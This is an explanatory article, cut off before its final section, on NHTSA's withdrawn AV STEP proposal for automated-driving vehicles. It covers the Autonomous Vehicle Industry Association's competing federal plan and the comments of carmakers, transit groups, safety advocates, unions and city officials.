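# The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's response to NHTSA's AV STEP proposal

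## What the AV STEP proposal offered and required

The ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP) was a voluntary US federal program for self-driving vehicles that never took effect. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, proposed the program in January 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026, citing the comments it had received and its own newer measures.

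A company that joined AV STEP would have accepted outside assessment, regular reporting and public disclosure. In return, it could have cited a federal review and, if needed, obtained a new kind of permission for vehicles that do not meet federal design rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), the trade group of Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and others, had backed the idea before NHTSA published the proposal. The terms were detailed, and without knowing them it is hard to judge whether the industry's response helped end the program.

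### The law as it stood in January 2025

Under US self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding rules on design and performance, and may then sell it or drive it on public roads without approval or other action from NHTSA. Those standards set no performance requirements for an ADS, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out. A company can therefore add sensors and software to a certified SUV and run it with nobody at the wheel, as long as the vehicle still complies with the standards, the additions create no unreasonable safety risk, and state law allows driverless operation.

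NHTSA's oversight of such a fleet mostly comes later, through defect investigations, recalls and the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. The agency called these tools "principally reactive" in its Federal Register proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025).

Vehicles with no place for a driver are harder to certify because many of the standards were written for vehicles with human drivers. For instance, they require mirrors and a foot-operated brake. NHTSA rewrote its occupant protection standards in 2022 to allow for vehicles without manual controls, but other obstacles remained, and a company that could not certify its vehicle needed an exemption.

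The general route to an exemption was 49 U.S.C. 30113. An applicant had to meet one of several statutory tests, such as showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The manufacturer may sell a vehicle built under such an exemption, and the exemption generally lasts for the vehicle's life. But the statute limits exemptions of this kind to 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any twelve months. NHTSA had received fewer than five such requests for ADS vehicles and had granted one, in 2020.

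A second route, under section 30114(a), covered vehicles for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes, but NHTSA had used it only for imports. From 2016 to the end of 2023, the agency let 293 imported ADS vehicles operate in 249 projects. It often checked a fixed route turn by turn first, and a company might need a new amendment to add a single stop. A third option helps established carmakers much more than start-ups. Congress lets companies that were already selling certified vehicles by December 2015 test noncompliant vehicles on public roads, as long as they do not sell them afterwards.

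All of this concerns the vehicle itself, while the states largely regulate how it operates, through traffic law, insurance rules and permits. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles. Arizona lets companies test without a human safety operator once they have notified its transportation department, according to Phelps' *NHTSA Proposes New Rule for Notice and Comment*. Under NHTSA's proposal, AV STEP would not override state or local law, and participants would have to obey it.

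NHTSA signed the notice on December 19, 2024 and announced it on December 20 (James, *NHTSA proposes rules for US vehicles with automated driving systems*, 2025). The notice appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, and comments were due by March 17. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) ranked the proposal among the agency's most significant actions on autonomous vehicles to date. A new president took office five days after publication, so the comments went to a different administration from the one that had written the proposal.

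### Who could join, and at which step

Vehicle manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators and system integrators (companies that fit an ADS into a particular vehicle) could apply, alone or jointly. At least part of the operation had to take place on public roads. Companies of these four kinds also had to keep operational control at all times, which meant authorizing trips, dispatching and maintaining vehicles, and dealing with the police. This requirement excluded privately owned cars, including the few then on sale that could drive themselves in limited conditions. The proposal also excluded driver assistance features that need constant human supervision.

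NHTSA divided participants into two steps according to whether trained "fallback personnel" continuously supervised the vehicle, ready to take control. Operations that always had fallback personnel on public roads belonged in Step 1, and those that ran without them belonged in Step 2. Remote staff who only advised the vehicle, for example on how to get round an obstacle, did not count as fallback personnel because they did not control it. A company could start at Step 2, but one that started at Step 1 would need a new application to move up.

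In a commercially significant restriction, the proposal would have barred vehicles that relied on fallback personnel from carrying members of the public at either step. NHTSA reasoned that a system that still needs a human backup has known limits or needs more validation, and it asked for comment on the ban. The proposal would also have prohibited remote driving, except to move a vehicle briefly after the ADS had begun pulling over or stopping because it could not continue safely. Companies would have had to request permission for any broader use of remote driving.

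### The application and the independent assessment

The application form had three parts. The first gave general information about the operation, covering the companies involved, the vehicle model, the sensors, the data the vehicle logs and the permits needed. The second was a Location Sheet for each place of operation, with boundaries, speeds, the maximum number of vehicles and the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions the system is built to handle. In the third, the applicant confirmed that it could submit the reports the program required and proposed its own measures for some of them.

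Beyond the form, the applicant had to explain how it identifies and follows traffic laws, including any conditions in which the ADS may break them, and what the vehicle does when something fails. It also had to describe how the vehicle deals with emergency workers and passengers with disabilities, and supply a plan for keeping its data secure and accurate.

The most demanding requirement was the independent assessment. NHTSA conceded that existing tests cannot conclusively determine whether an ADS is safe, and it thought the data and methods for a performance standard did not yet exist. So it proposed to evaluate the quality of a company's reasoning and engineering instead. An outside assessor would review the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor would ask whether the evidence supports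 the claims, then examine nine aspects in detail, from hazard identification to the accuracy of the software tools used in evaluation. The assessor would also review management, including whether leaders encourage or quietly discourage reports of safety problems.

The assessor would also identify the relevant industry standards and record full, partial or no conformance with each. NHTSA did not require companies to meet any particular standard, because it considered none mature enough. Finally, the assessment would cover community engagement, staff training and the capacity to capture data.

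To keep assessors independent, NHTSA proposed barring any who belonged to or held a stake in a party with a financial interest in the application, or whose fee depended on the result. Someone who had helped design the product could still serve as an assessor if the applicant disclosed that involvement. Applicants would also have to list earlier assessments, including any they had broken off, so that NHTSA could spot companies shopping for a favorable one. NHTSA could reject an applicant even if its assessment was favorable.

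### Review and terms

NHTSA would first check the application and probably meet the applicant and the assessor. It would then send follow-up questions and, once it had the answers, issue a preliminary determination with proposed terms. The determination would normally become final on the tenth business day. If the applicant kept asking for changes, NHTSA could close the matter after 60 days, unless it had granted a longer extension. The first two phases had no deadline, so an applicant would have little idea of when a decision would come.

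The final letter would set the step, the vehicles and their maximum number, the permitted uses, the locations, the duration and the companies essential to the operation. NHTSA could add other terms case by case. Admission would mean that the applicant had shown well-documented engineering processes and the resources to deal with safety concerns. NHTSA said explicitly that admission would not be "an assurance of safety", and it kept its recall powers.

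### Reports, publication and removal

Every quarter, a participant would report, for each location, how many vehicles it had run and the miles driven with the ADS engaged, broken down by zip code, hour of day and the presence of onboard fallback personnel. It would also report minor contacts with people or objects, harsh braking and acceleration, unplanned interruptions to automated driving, and each time staff had to go out and recover a vehicle. Step 1 participants would add measures of how well their fallback personnel performed. Step 2 participants would add details of every stop a vehicle made because it could not or should not continue, and measures of safety performance and of adherence to the design and to internal safety processes.

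Some events called for a separate report:

- Crashes, largely on the terms of the Standing General Order, but including those in which the ADS was not engaged. For the most urgent cases the participant would send any video.
- Traffic violations, whether a police officer had issued a citation or the company simply knew of the offense.
- Changes in the share of Step 2 vehicles using fallback personnel.

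The letter would define which updates were large enough to report, and an independent assessor would judge whether each of those materially affected the earlier assessment. If it did, the company needed NHTSA's written approval before making the change; otherwise, seven days' notice was enough. Because developers revise this software constantly, the reporting thresholds would have mattered a great deal. NHTSA invited applicants to propose their own and said they should exclude routine changes.

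NHTSA planned to publish the basic facts of each application when it arrived, the industry standards with which the vehicle fully conformed, and the final letter. It would also publish vehicle numbers, zip codes and recovery events from the quarterly reports. Companies could not claim confidentiality for the items NHTSA planned to publish, though the agency might redact parts of a letter. NHTSA did not propose to publish mileage but asked whether it should.

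NHTSA could narrow a participant's terms, suspend it or remove it because of doubts about safety, missed reports or unreliable information, without first finding a safety defect. Restrictions would ordinarily take effect ten business days after notice, or immediately in severe cases. NHTSA said it would prefer narrow measures, such as keeping vehicles away from an intersection where they have had problems.

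### The new exemptions

AV STEP would have opened section 30114(a) to vehicles built in the United States and, more cautiously, to commercial service. Under the import program, NHTSA had typically barred fares and delivery fees. AV STEP would have let a company charge them if it had a purpose on the statutory list, such as research or demonstration, and showed that the purpose served a public interest and not just a private one. The legal basis for this does not look secure, because the same list includes racing events and "show, or display", and a large fleet of robotaxis charging fares does not obviously fit. NHTSA answered that the statute does not prohibit commercial activity if a listed purpose is met.

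The proposal's attraction for companies was that it set no fixed ceiling on vehicle numbers. NHTSA would set a maximum for each participant, and a company below its maximum could add matching vehicles by notifying the agency. The exemption would cover them after 30 days unless NHTSA objected. An applicant would have to compare its vehicle's safety with that of a compliant vehicle and describe how it had reduced the risks, but it would not have to meet section 30113's statutory tests. In exchange, the exemption would last only while the company participated in the program. The company would have to label the vehicles as possibly not meeting the federal safety standards and, unless NHTSA agreed otherwise, keep ownership and possession of them. NHTSA expected manufacturers to keep using section 30113 for vehicles meant for sale.

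The other exemption, under section 30122(c), concerned retrofits. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers, repair shops and rental companies from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard. Adding an ADS to a certified car might disable such equipment, and NHTSA's regulations had no procedure for granting an exemption. NHTSA took no position on when a retrofit would break the rule, but it proposed a way to request an exemption and estimated that about one application in fifteen would use it.

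### The lighter alternative and the costs

NHTSA recognized that companies whose vehicles already met the standards had the weakest reason to join. It hoped that they would value public trust, and that insurers, cities and business partners would prefer participants. It also described a "less stringent" alternative, an entry level for compliant vehicles with limited reporting and no substantive technical review. NHTSA accepted that this might attract more of these companies, but left it out of the main proposal because the public might read too much into such membership and companies could join without a real commitment to safety. NHTSA invited comment on all aspects of the proposal, so commenters could still argue for the alternative.

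NHTSA put the pool of eligible companies at about 60 and expected five applications a year, with an average of 17 active participants over the first seven years. It estimated that an application would take 1,211 hours of work and cost $506,732, and that participation would take 2,081 hours and cost $212,138 a year. Adding its own expenses, it arrived at $7,252,775 a year for the whole program. (The notice's paperwork section prints $6,252,775, but the parts listed there add up to the higher figure.)

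The application figure makes the program look a little less expensive than it would have been. NHTSA assumed that an assessor would charge $800,000 but counted only half of that, because it guessed that half of the applicants would have commissioned an assessment anyway. A company that would not have done so would have paid roughly $907,000. NHTSA acknowledged that assessment costs were largely unknown.

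### Two applicants compared

Suppose a company runs 200 certified electric SUVs with steering wheels as a driverless ride-hailing service in two cities. It applies for Step 2 with the general form, two Location Sheets, its protocols, its data plan and the independent assessment. Based on NHTSA's unit costs, the application costs about $114,000 in staff time, plus $800,000 for the assessor if the company has no usable assessment already. Reporting and amendments then cost around $234,000 a year. In return, the company gets a published federal letter that it can show to a city council or an insurer, but no new permission to operate. If it came to dislike the terms, it could leave the program and keep operating under state law and NHTSA's ordinary recall powers.

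A second company has built 200 robotaxis in the United States with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It files everything the first company files, plus an exemption form listing each standard the vehicle fails and what the company has done about the resulting risk. On the form, it also compares how well its vehicle and a compliant one protect passengers and pedestrians, confirms that it is insured, proposes labels and states how many vehicles it will want over time. Because it plans to charge fares, it must also name a purpose, such as research or demonstration, and explain how that purpose serves the public interest.

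If NHTSA agrees, federal law allows the second company to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis on public roads, with no fixed limit on fleet size. The company still needs any permits the state requires. It could face a civil penalty for breaking the terms of the exemption, and if its participation ended, it would have to take the robotaxis off public roads unless another exemption covered them.

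## What AVIA supported and what it objected to

AVIA's members include Waymo, which has mostly fitted its system to ordinary production cars, and Zoox, which built a robotaxi with no steering wheel. A trade group representing both had reason to want federal rules that would reassure the public and a way for vehicles to operate without meeting standards written for human drivers.

Jeff Farrah, the group's chief executive, spoke for it in Congress, and Ariel Wolf was its general counsel. *Looking Under the Hood* (Farrah, 2025), his June testimony to a House subcommittee, listed 27 members, ranging from truck developers such as Aurora and Kodiak to Ford, General Motors, Uber, UPS and the retailer Discount Tire. By February 2026 the list had grown to 33, with Amazon, Honda and Rivian among the additions. Tesla is on neither list. AVIA's stated mission covers vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 of the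 industry's automation scale, which need no human ready to take over. The group wants these vehicles on the road quickly and wants the United States to be ahead of China.

### Support before the text existed

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) wanted something like AV STEP before NHTSA announced it. In its *AVIA Letter to Secretary Buttigieg* (2023), sent to the transportation secretary on March 1, the group asked for a national demonstration and deployment program and for quick decisions on exemption petitions companies had already filed. Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting administrator, announced AV STEP at a conference that July. According to Automotive Dive, NHTSA was due to publish the text in November, but it missed the date.

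In December 2023, 18 organizations wrote to Pete Buttigieg urging him to speed up the AV STEP proposal. The copy posted as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition letter to USDOT on A Vs19* (2023) is dated December 8, but Hope (2023), in *Self-Driving Industry Wants Federal Help*, says the letter was published on December 7. Automotive Dive calls it a "Thursday letter," and December 7 was a Thursday. AVIA is listed first among the signatories, which also include trade groups for carmakers, truckers and technology companies, the National Federation of the Blind, and the United Spinal Association.

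The signatories urged the department to "move forward expeditiously" with a proposed rule on AV STEP. They argued that the program could speed the deployment of vehicles whose designs need exemptions, and that its data would help NHTSA write standards sooner. They also wanted the department to assert its jurisdiction over vehicle design, construction and performance.

In October, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck and severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permit. In November, 26 labor unions demanded more federal oversight. A federal program could offer some reassurance, and Carlson had promoted AV STEP partly on that ground.

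However, the letter endorsed only an outline of the program. Carlson had said that companies would have to demonstrate safety and supply information about their operations, so the signatories knew there would be conditions. But Automotive Dive's account of the speech does not mention an outside assessor.

### A rival plan

NHTSA released the text of its AV STEP proposal on December 20, 2024, and AVIA published a federal plan on January 7. Farrah (2025) presented the plan to a wider audience in an article with the same title, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *AVIA Publishes Federal Policy Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the plan builds on a federal framework from 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. The firm suggested that AVIA may have timed the release to attract the attention of Sean Duffy, the incoming transportation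 secretary, whom AVIA had endorsed. Duffy was a promising audience, since he stressed at his confirmation hearing the need for clear rules to replace a confusing state-by-state patchwork (Wilson, Mizerak and Telegen, 2025, *What NHTSA's Autonomous Vehicle Proposal Means for Cos*).

The firm's summary lists the plan's five recommendations to NHTSA: two new binding standards, a national database, changes to the existing standards and, last, a "voluntary USDOT AV Demonstration Program."

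No copy of AVIA's own comment on AV STEP, if it filed one, has been found, so its views on particular provisions are unknown. On March 17, 2025, the day comments closed, AVIA joined 13 other organizations in a letter to Duffy, which the Consumer Technology Association (2025) published. They asked NHTSA to turn the 2020 framework into a proposed rule "as urgently as possible" and to confirm at once that vehicles without a human driver need no manual controls. The letter does not mention AV STEP, although 11 of its 14 signatories had signed the 2023 letter urging NHTSA to propose it.

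The omission of AV STEP from a short list of priorities is weak evidence that the groups opposed it. They may have addressed it separately, and a letter to a new administration was a poor place to promote its predecessor's program. Still, the omission shows that AV STEP was no longer what these groups most wanted from the department.

### What the plan would require

Farrah's June 2025 testimony restated the plan in detail. It began with a new Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard under which each manufacturer would certify that its ADS had passed a core set of "behavioral competency tests". The tests would cover:

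- detecting other road users and responding to them
- recognizing the limits of the conditions the system can handle
- responding to active emergency vehicles
- handing control back to a human, in systems that rely on one to take over
- otherwise reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

A second standard would require a safety case from every manufacturer whose ADS is in commercial use. The safety case would describe the system, explain how it performs the whole driving task, and set out the engineering methods and evidence behind the claim of safety. It would cover the system's safety performance and how the system detects and responds to crashes. The manufacturer would keep the safety case and provide it "upon request".

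NHTSA would also run a National AV Safety Data Repository for regulators and the public. Farrah wanted it to hold only "material and relevant" data, with a minimum damage threshold for reportable crashes and strict protection for business secrets, which Farrah argued would encourage manufacturers to cooperate. The January plan would also extend the deadline for reporting an incident from the existing one day to 120 hours.

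AVIA also wanted clarification that requirements for manual controls and certain dashboard indicators do not apply to vehicles that only ever drive themselves. It wanted Congress to declare that the law against disabling safety equipment does not prohibit making a car's manual controls inaccessible for safety reasons while the car drives itself. AV STEP would have handled that problem through a new exemption procedure, but the declaration AVIA wanted would make such an exemption unnecessary.

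The rest of the plan had little to do with AV STEP. AVIA proposed mandatory cybersecurity and privacy plans, bigger budgets for the regulators, and a ban on state licensing rules that would keep disabled people from riding alone. For trucks, it asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, a separate agency, to codify its 2018 interpretation that its rules do not require a human driver on board. AV STEP could not have settled this question, which mattered a lot to the truck developers among AVIA's members.

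### AVIA's plan beside AV STEP

AVIA published no such comparison in its testimony. The one below is an independent reading of its 2025 proposals against NHTSA's text.

| | AV STEP | AVIA's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody; companies choose to apply | Every manufacturer of an ADS in commercial use |
| Driving tests | No set tests | A core set, with manufacturers certifying their own results |
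| Who checks the safety case | An independent assessor, then NHTSA, before admission | Nobody automatically; the manufacturer supplies it on request |
| What companies report | Quarterly operating data for each location, including minor contacts and harsh braking, plus reports of crashes and traffic violations | Incidents, with a damage threshold for crashes |
| What the public sees | Basic facts of applications, NHTSA's terms, vehicle numbers, zip codes and recoveries of stranded vehicles | Incident data located by state, without confidential business information |
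| How a company gets an exemption | By applying to the program, with no fixed ceiling on vehicle numbers | Through the existing routes or a voluntary program, but revised standards would leave fewer vehicles needing one |

AVIA's plan is stricter on coverage, because a careless developer with a compliant vehicle could have stayed out of AV STEP but not out of a federal standard. AVIA would also have tested driving directly, though only through self-certification. NHTSA did not think it yet had the data and methods to test driving directly.

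The plan would provide much weaker outside scrutiny, because a safety case might go unread until something went wrong. Local residents would also learn less, because state-level figures wouldn't show how many robotaxis operate in their neighborhood.

AVIA's demonstration program would have been an "enhanced pathway" for vehicles that fail current standards but are at least as safe as vehicles that meet them. On paper, that safety test is stricter than AV STEP's, which asked applicants to compare their vehicle with a compliant one but did not require it to be as safe. But AVIA also wanted to widen the testing exception that Congress had given to established carmakers in 2015. The January plan would have opened it to all developers, and Farrah told the House that companies should be able to use it to assess "commercial viability through public participation and goods movement". Because the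 exception requires no case-by-case permission from NHTSA, a start-up could then have carried passengers in noncompliant robotaxis without an independent assessment. AV STEP's exemption offered much the same freedom, but only with that assessment. Neither Farrah's House testimony nor the firm's summary of the January plan includes a request to raise the ceiling of 2,500 vehicles on ordinary exemptions. Few of AVIA's members would have needed a higher ceiling if Congress and NHTSA had granted AVIA's other requests.

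### What AVIA resisted

AVIA wanted safety cases, crash reports and cybersecurity plans to be compulsory. As far as its documents show, it objected to outsiders judging a company's safety case before a vehicle that already meets federal standards goes into service.

Farrah's House testimony contains no explicit objection to independent assessors. The closest it comes is a condition that the demonstration program "should not come at the expense of" existing exemption processes, self-certification or rulemaking. AV STEP was voluntary and left self-certification legally untouched, but if city councils or insurers had come to favor participants, as NHTSA hoped, a company with legal vehicles would have been under pressure to pay for an outside assessment. In the longer term, the information NHTSA gathered could also have become the basis for binding standards, as Wilson and colleagues point out.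 Farrah did not state either concern, but together they would explain the condition.

AVIA had a better reason to put standards first. Its main complaint was about the states, 26 of which had laws on deploying autonomous vehicles by mid-2025. AV STEP would not have overridden any of those laws, whereas a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard displaces any differing state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Even a generous voluntary program is therefore a poor substitute for a company that wants one set of design rules across the country.

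The argument that outside review is unnecessary is less convincing. Farrah's evidence for the safety of autonomous vehicles is strong but comes overwhelmingly from one company, Waymo. The testimony cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re of 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles, which found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. It also cites Waymo's own review of 56.7 million miles, which found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries. These results are good evidence about Waymo, but they don't show whether a newer developer with different software and a fraction of the mileage is safe. An outside assessor would be most useful for that kind of company.

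AVIA responds that NHTSA can demand records, investigate and order recalls. These powers mostly apply after a vehicle is already in service, which is the weakness AV STEP was supposed to address. The requested increase in NHTSA funding would help if Congress granted it, because agency staff need time to ask for safety cases and read them.

AVIA's position on data also contains some tension. In 2026 Farrah told senators that crash data collected under NHTSA's Standing General Order supported the industry's safety record. Those data are persuasive partly because companies must report crashes and cannot choose which to leave out. A damage threshold might exclude only trivial scrapes, as AVIA presumably intended, but one set too high would make the industry's safety claim harder to check.

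### What AVIA kept and changed by 2026

In October 2025, AVIA repeated its plan to the Transportation Department in *AVIA Response to DOT* (2025), a filing about research priorities. The following month it helped launch United for Autonomy, a coalition that includes disability organizations, truckers and the US Chamber of Commerce. Farrah's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), kept the plan's safety case, data repository, confidentiality protections and changes to existing standards.

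Farrah dropped the competency tests as a separate requirement. Farrah now proposed that a manufacturer "explain" within its safety case how the system meets a list of competencies, which was somewhat longer than before and included obeying local traffic laws. A regulator can check a test result, but someone has to judge whether an explanation is adequate, and the plan still didn't provide for anyone to do that routinely. Farrah also no longer described the safety case requirement as a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, and asked only for a "rulemaking". Farrah gave no reason for either change in the testimony. Both made the plan less demanding and removed the one way it had required more proof of driving ability than AV STEP did.

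AVIA also softened its support for state oversight. In June 2025, its published principles favored state laws that give transportation regulators "a meaningful role" in overseeing deployment. The version in the Senate testimony omits that phrase, although Farrah still praised state deployment laws and hoped more states would pass them.

Farrah went further on exemptions, saying Congress should let developers "conduct commercial operations" under the testing exception, including carrying members of the public and freight.

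By then, AVIA was concentrating on Congress. Farrah said several bills, including the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, already contained many of AVIA's priorities. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), that bill then stalled, at least temporarily, because House members left it out of their surface transportation bill.

Farrah told the senators that AVIA did not want "an entirely new regulatory structure", but he still asked for a voluntary demonstration program. The program he described was more like AV STEP than the previous June's version had been. It would offer "uniform federal rules" and oversight for participants "admitted into the program", and would give NHTSA operating data beyond what the repository collected. The request no longer included the warning about self-certification and existing exemptions. AV STEP was still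 formally pending, but Farrah's list of requests did not name it.

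## What other industry groups, safety advocates, cities and unions said

Carmakers, transit operators, safety groups, cities and unions left a clearer record of their views on AV STEP than AVIA did. NHTSA's docket shows 38 comments on the proposal, and several commenters published their letters or later summarized them. None of the groups discussed below wanted the program exactly as NHTSA drafted it.

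### Carmakers' conditional support

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents every major carmaker except Tesla, according to Schwab in *Federal regulators propose new plan for evaluating self-driving vehicle tech*. Some of its members, including Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen, also appear on the list of AVIA members that Farrah gave Congress in June 2025, so a tally of industry objections could count these companies twice.

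The two groups' interests differ because AVIA represents developers of vehicles that never need a human to take over, while the Alliance also represents companies that want to sell Level 3 cars. These cars drive themselves in limited conditions and otherwise hand control back to the person in the driver's seat. NHTSA gave the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which had a California permit for highways only, in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour.

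On the day NHTSA released the proposal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) called it "a positive step forward" but complained about the "arbitrary cap" of 2,500 exempt vehicles. In a more guarded comment filed on March 17, the Alliance (2025) still hoped the process would succeed but saw a "high likelihood" that, for most potential applicants, the reporting burdens would outweigh the benefit of joining.

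Some of the Alliance's complaints about reporting are persuasive. A company whose system works on any US highway would have had to track every zip code its cars passed through. NHTSA also wanted companies to report traffic violations even when police had issued no ticket, and the Alliance feared that this could mean reporting every instance of speeding within five days. NHTSA had said companies would have no duty to search for violations, but the Alliance could not see how they would avoid it. It wanted to limit the requirement to ticketed offenses. That would be much easier to administer, but it would leave out violations the police missed or let go, so the figures would partly reflect how closely police were watching.

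The Alliance also objected to reporting crashes that happened while the ADS was off, and to counting "jerk", meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. It argued that jerk alone mostly indicates an uncomfortable ride, and that the counts of harsh braking and acceleration would include the dangerous cases anyway. In general, it wanted NHTSA to collect only the data the agency needed to write safety standards for ADS.

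A company would also have had to pay for its safety case and an outside assessment before it knew what terms NHTSA would set or how many vehicles it could run. The Alliance asked NHTSA to write common terms into the rule and to answer every application within 180 days. Under its proposal, an application would count as approved if NHTSA missed the deadline. As precedent, the Alliance cited a regulation that gives NHTSA 120 days to decide certain exemption petitions. But that regulation concerns anti-theft equipment, where a mistaken approval does much less harm than one for a driverless car.

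To make participation in AV STEP more valuable, the Alliance also asked for exemptions covering many vehicles and for the program to override state and local rules on the design, construction and performance of participants' vehicles. States would keep control of traffic law, registration and licensing. The Alliance named no legal basis for overriding state law through a voluntary program instead of a binding standard.

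### A blunter verdict from transit

The ACES Mobility Coalition, which promotes shared automated transport, told NHTSA that AV STEP "introduces unnecessary reporting burdens and new operational restrictions" and offers no "meaningful regulatory or safety benefits". The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes the coalition in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

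ACES is an unusual industry group because nine public transit agencies founded it, together with the shuttle company Beep, in October 2023, according to *US public transit agencies join forces to drive AV reform* (Carey, 2023). Its 2026 officers include the chief executive of Metra, Chicago's commuter railroad, and the city manager of Altamonte Springs, Florida, according to Traffic Technology Today. Beep is not on AVIA's June 2025 member list, but ACES, AVIA and the Alliance all signed the 2023 letter, posted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that urged the government to move faster on AV STEP. ACES therefore supported the general idea of the program but rejected the version NHTSA wrote.

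ACES's verdict goes too far, because an exemption with no fixed limit on the number of vehicles is a regulatory benefit. That benefit may not have been worth much to ACES's members, though, since a transit agency with imported shuttles could already use the import exemption if it did not need to charge fares.

The US Chamber of Commerce wrote to Duffy three weeks after comments closed. Crenshaw (2025), who runs the Chamber's technology center, asked the department to build on the policies of Trump's first term while "deprioritizing efforts from the previous administration". The Chamber wanted binding standards on behavioral competency and safety cases, both of which AVIA had proposed in January.

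### Who should check a safety case

Both sides criticized AV STEP's independent assessment requirement. The Alliance asked who would count as an acceptable assessor, what evidence would be enough, and how the requirement could fit with self-certification. It also doubted that outside bodies could do the assessments. It wanted manufacturers to certify their own safety cases, as they do their vehicles.

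The comparison is weak at present. A manufacturer that certifies a car's brakes declares that the car stops within a set distance, and NHTSA can measure this on a track. A safety case is an argument, and nobody can run an equivalent test on it without an agreed standard. The Alliance partly conceded this when it said that a federal standard for ADS would have to be objective and that it expected AV STEP to help produce one.

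In a June 2025 statement to a House subcommittee, the National Safety Council (2025), a nonprofit with more than 13,000 member companies, summed up its AV STEP comments as three demands: a mandatory federal standard for ADS, fallback personnel in passenger vehicles, and no ceding of NHTSA's authority to independent assessors. NHTSA could still reject an applicant with a favorable assessment, but there was a real risk that it would defer to assessors in practice. The Alliance argued that NHTSA's own review should be "relatively uncomplicated" because the assessor would already have done most of the technical work.

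The Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, which represents 37 unions, asked who would hold the assessors accountable. Its comment, *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025), compared them with the outside doctors who must evaluate aviation workers before they can get a medical exemption. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates those doctors and can decertify one who clears people it later decides should have failed. The department found nothing similar in AV STEP and feared that companies would have no incentive to hire a thorough assessor. This is probably the most useful objection to the assessment that any of these groups made, because it suggests a fix. NHTSA's conflict-of-interest rules would have kept out assessors with a stake in the result, but an accreditation system could also have dealt with careless ones.

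### Fallback staff, passengers and workers

The Alliance wanted NHTSA to drop its ban on carrying the public in vehicles with fallback personnel, and to remove the limits on fares. It warned that companies might remove these supervisors early to start carrying passengers, even if they saw benefits in keeping them. That seems plausible. The ban would not have covered the Alliance's other examples, staff who change tires or help passengers, because NHTSA's definition of fallback personnel included only people who continuously supervise the driving. The ban may also be part of what ACES meant by "operational restrictions", since a shuttle that still needed a supervisor could not have carried the public under the program.

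The National Safety Council wanted to require supervisors, which would have ended the driverless rides that Waymo was already selling in several cities. It also opposed removing steering wheels and pedals for now, arguing that travelers should have a chance to take over if the technology fails. The council cited no evidence to the House that a passenger taking over would make the trip safer.

The unions were uneasy about vehicles both with and without human supervisors. The Transportation Trades Department called the supervisor's role "novel and ill-defined" and warned of over-reliance and mental strain. It said that without a human driver, the danger would shift to firefighters, mechanics and roadside crews who have to deal with the vehicle. The department asked NHTSA to require worker protections and to weigh effects on labor when deciding whether a commercial exemption serves the public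 interest. The Alliance had asked for nearly the opposite because it considered labor, equity and access important but secondary to the safety case, at least at first.

The department misread the proposal when it claimed that AV STEP had no specific enforcement mechanisms. NHTSA could have restricted, suspended or removed a participant, though removal would have been a light penalty for a company with compliant vehicles.

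The unions had not ruled out a federal program in advance. In March 2024, the department and one of its affiliates set out criteria for judging such a program in the Transport Workers Union's *Public transportation labor considerations in potential DOT/NHTSA AV pilot program* (2024). Relations were worse a year later. The joint industry letter of March 17, 2025, which AVIA and the Alliance both signed, also asked for driverless trucks, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025). In the *TWU Tech Newsletter*, the Transport Workers Union's president called the industry's campaign "a cynical attempt from Big Tech" to overturn safety rules.

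### What cities and the public would learn

Among the proposal's critics, city officials were the most supportive. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) backed the reporting requirements, including how many vehicles are on city streets, where they run, how many rely on fallback drivers and how many traffic violations they commit. It also supported requiring companies that seek commercial exemptions to show a public interest. But in *Cities Deserve a Say in AV STEP Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, a summary of its comment, NACTO criticized the process for giving industry "near-complete oversight" of vehicle design, deployment, operations and even the definition of safety. It wanted local governments to help review exemptions, because residents hold city officials responsible for what happens on their streets.

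"Near-complete" is too strong for a program in which NHTSA set the terms, although applicants would have proposed some of their own measures. The case for local knowledge is stronger. The Transport Workers Union cited a Washington Post report that Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and that the city's transit lost two hours and 12 minutes of service because Waymo vehicles blocked or hit buses and trams. That is a tiny loss over a year, but a city notices such problems, which a federal safety agency may miss. NACTO's remedy would slow decisions, especially for a company that wants to operate in many cities. It would also conflict with the Alliance's request to override local rules.

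The Alliance welcomed publishing data but wanted NHTSA to add context, such as how automated vehicles perform relative to conventionally driven ones. This is a fair request, since a large fleet can have more incidents than a small one even if it is safer. To allow a fair comparison, NHTSA would also have to publish mileage, which it had not proposed to do.

### Whether companies would join

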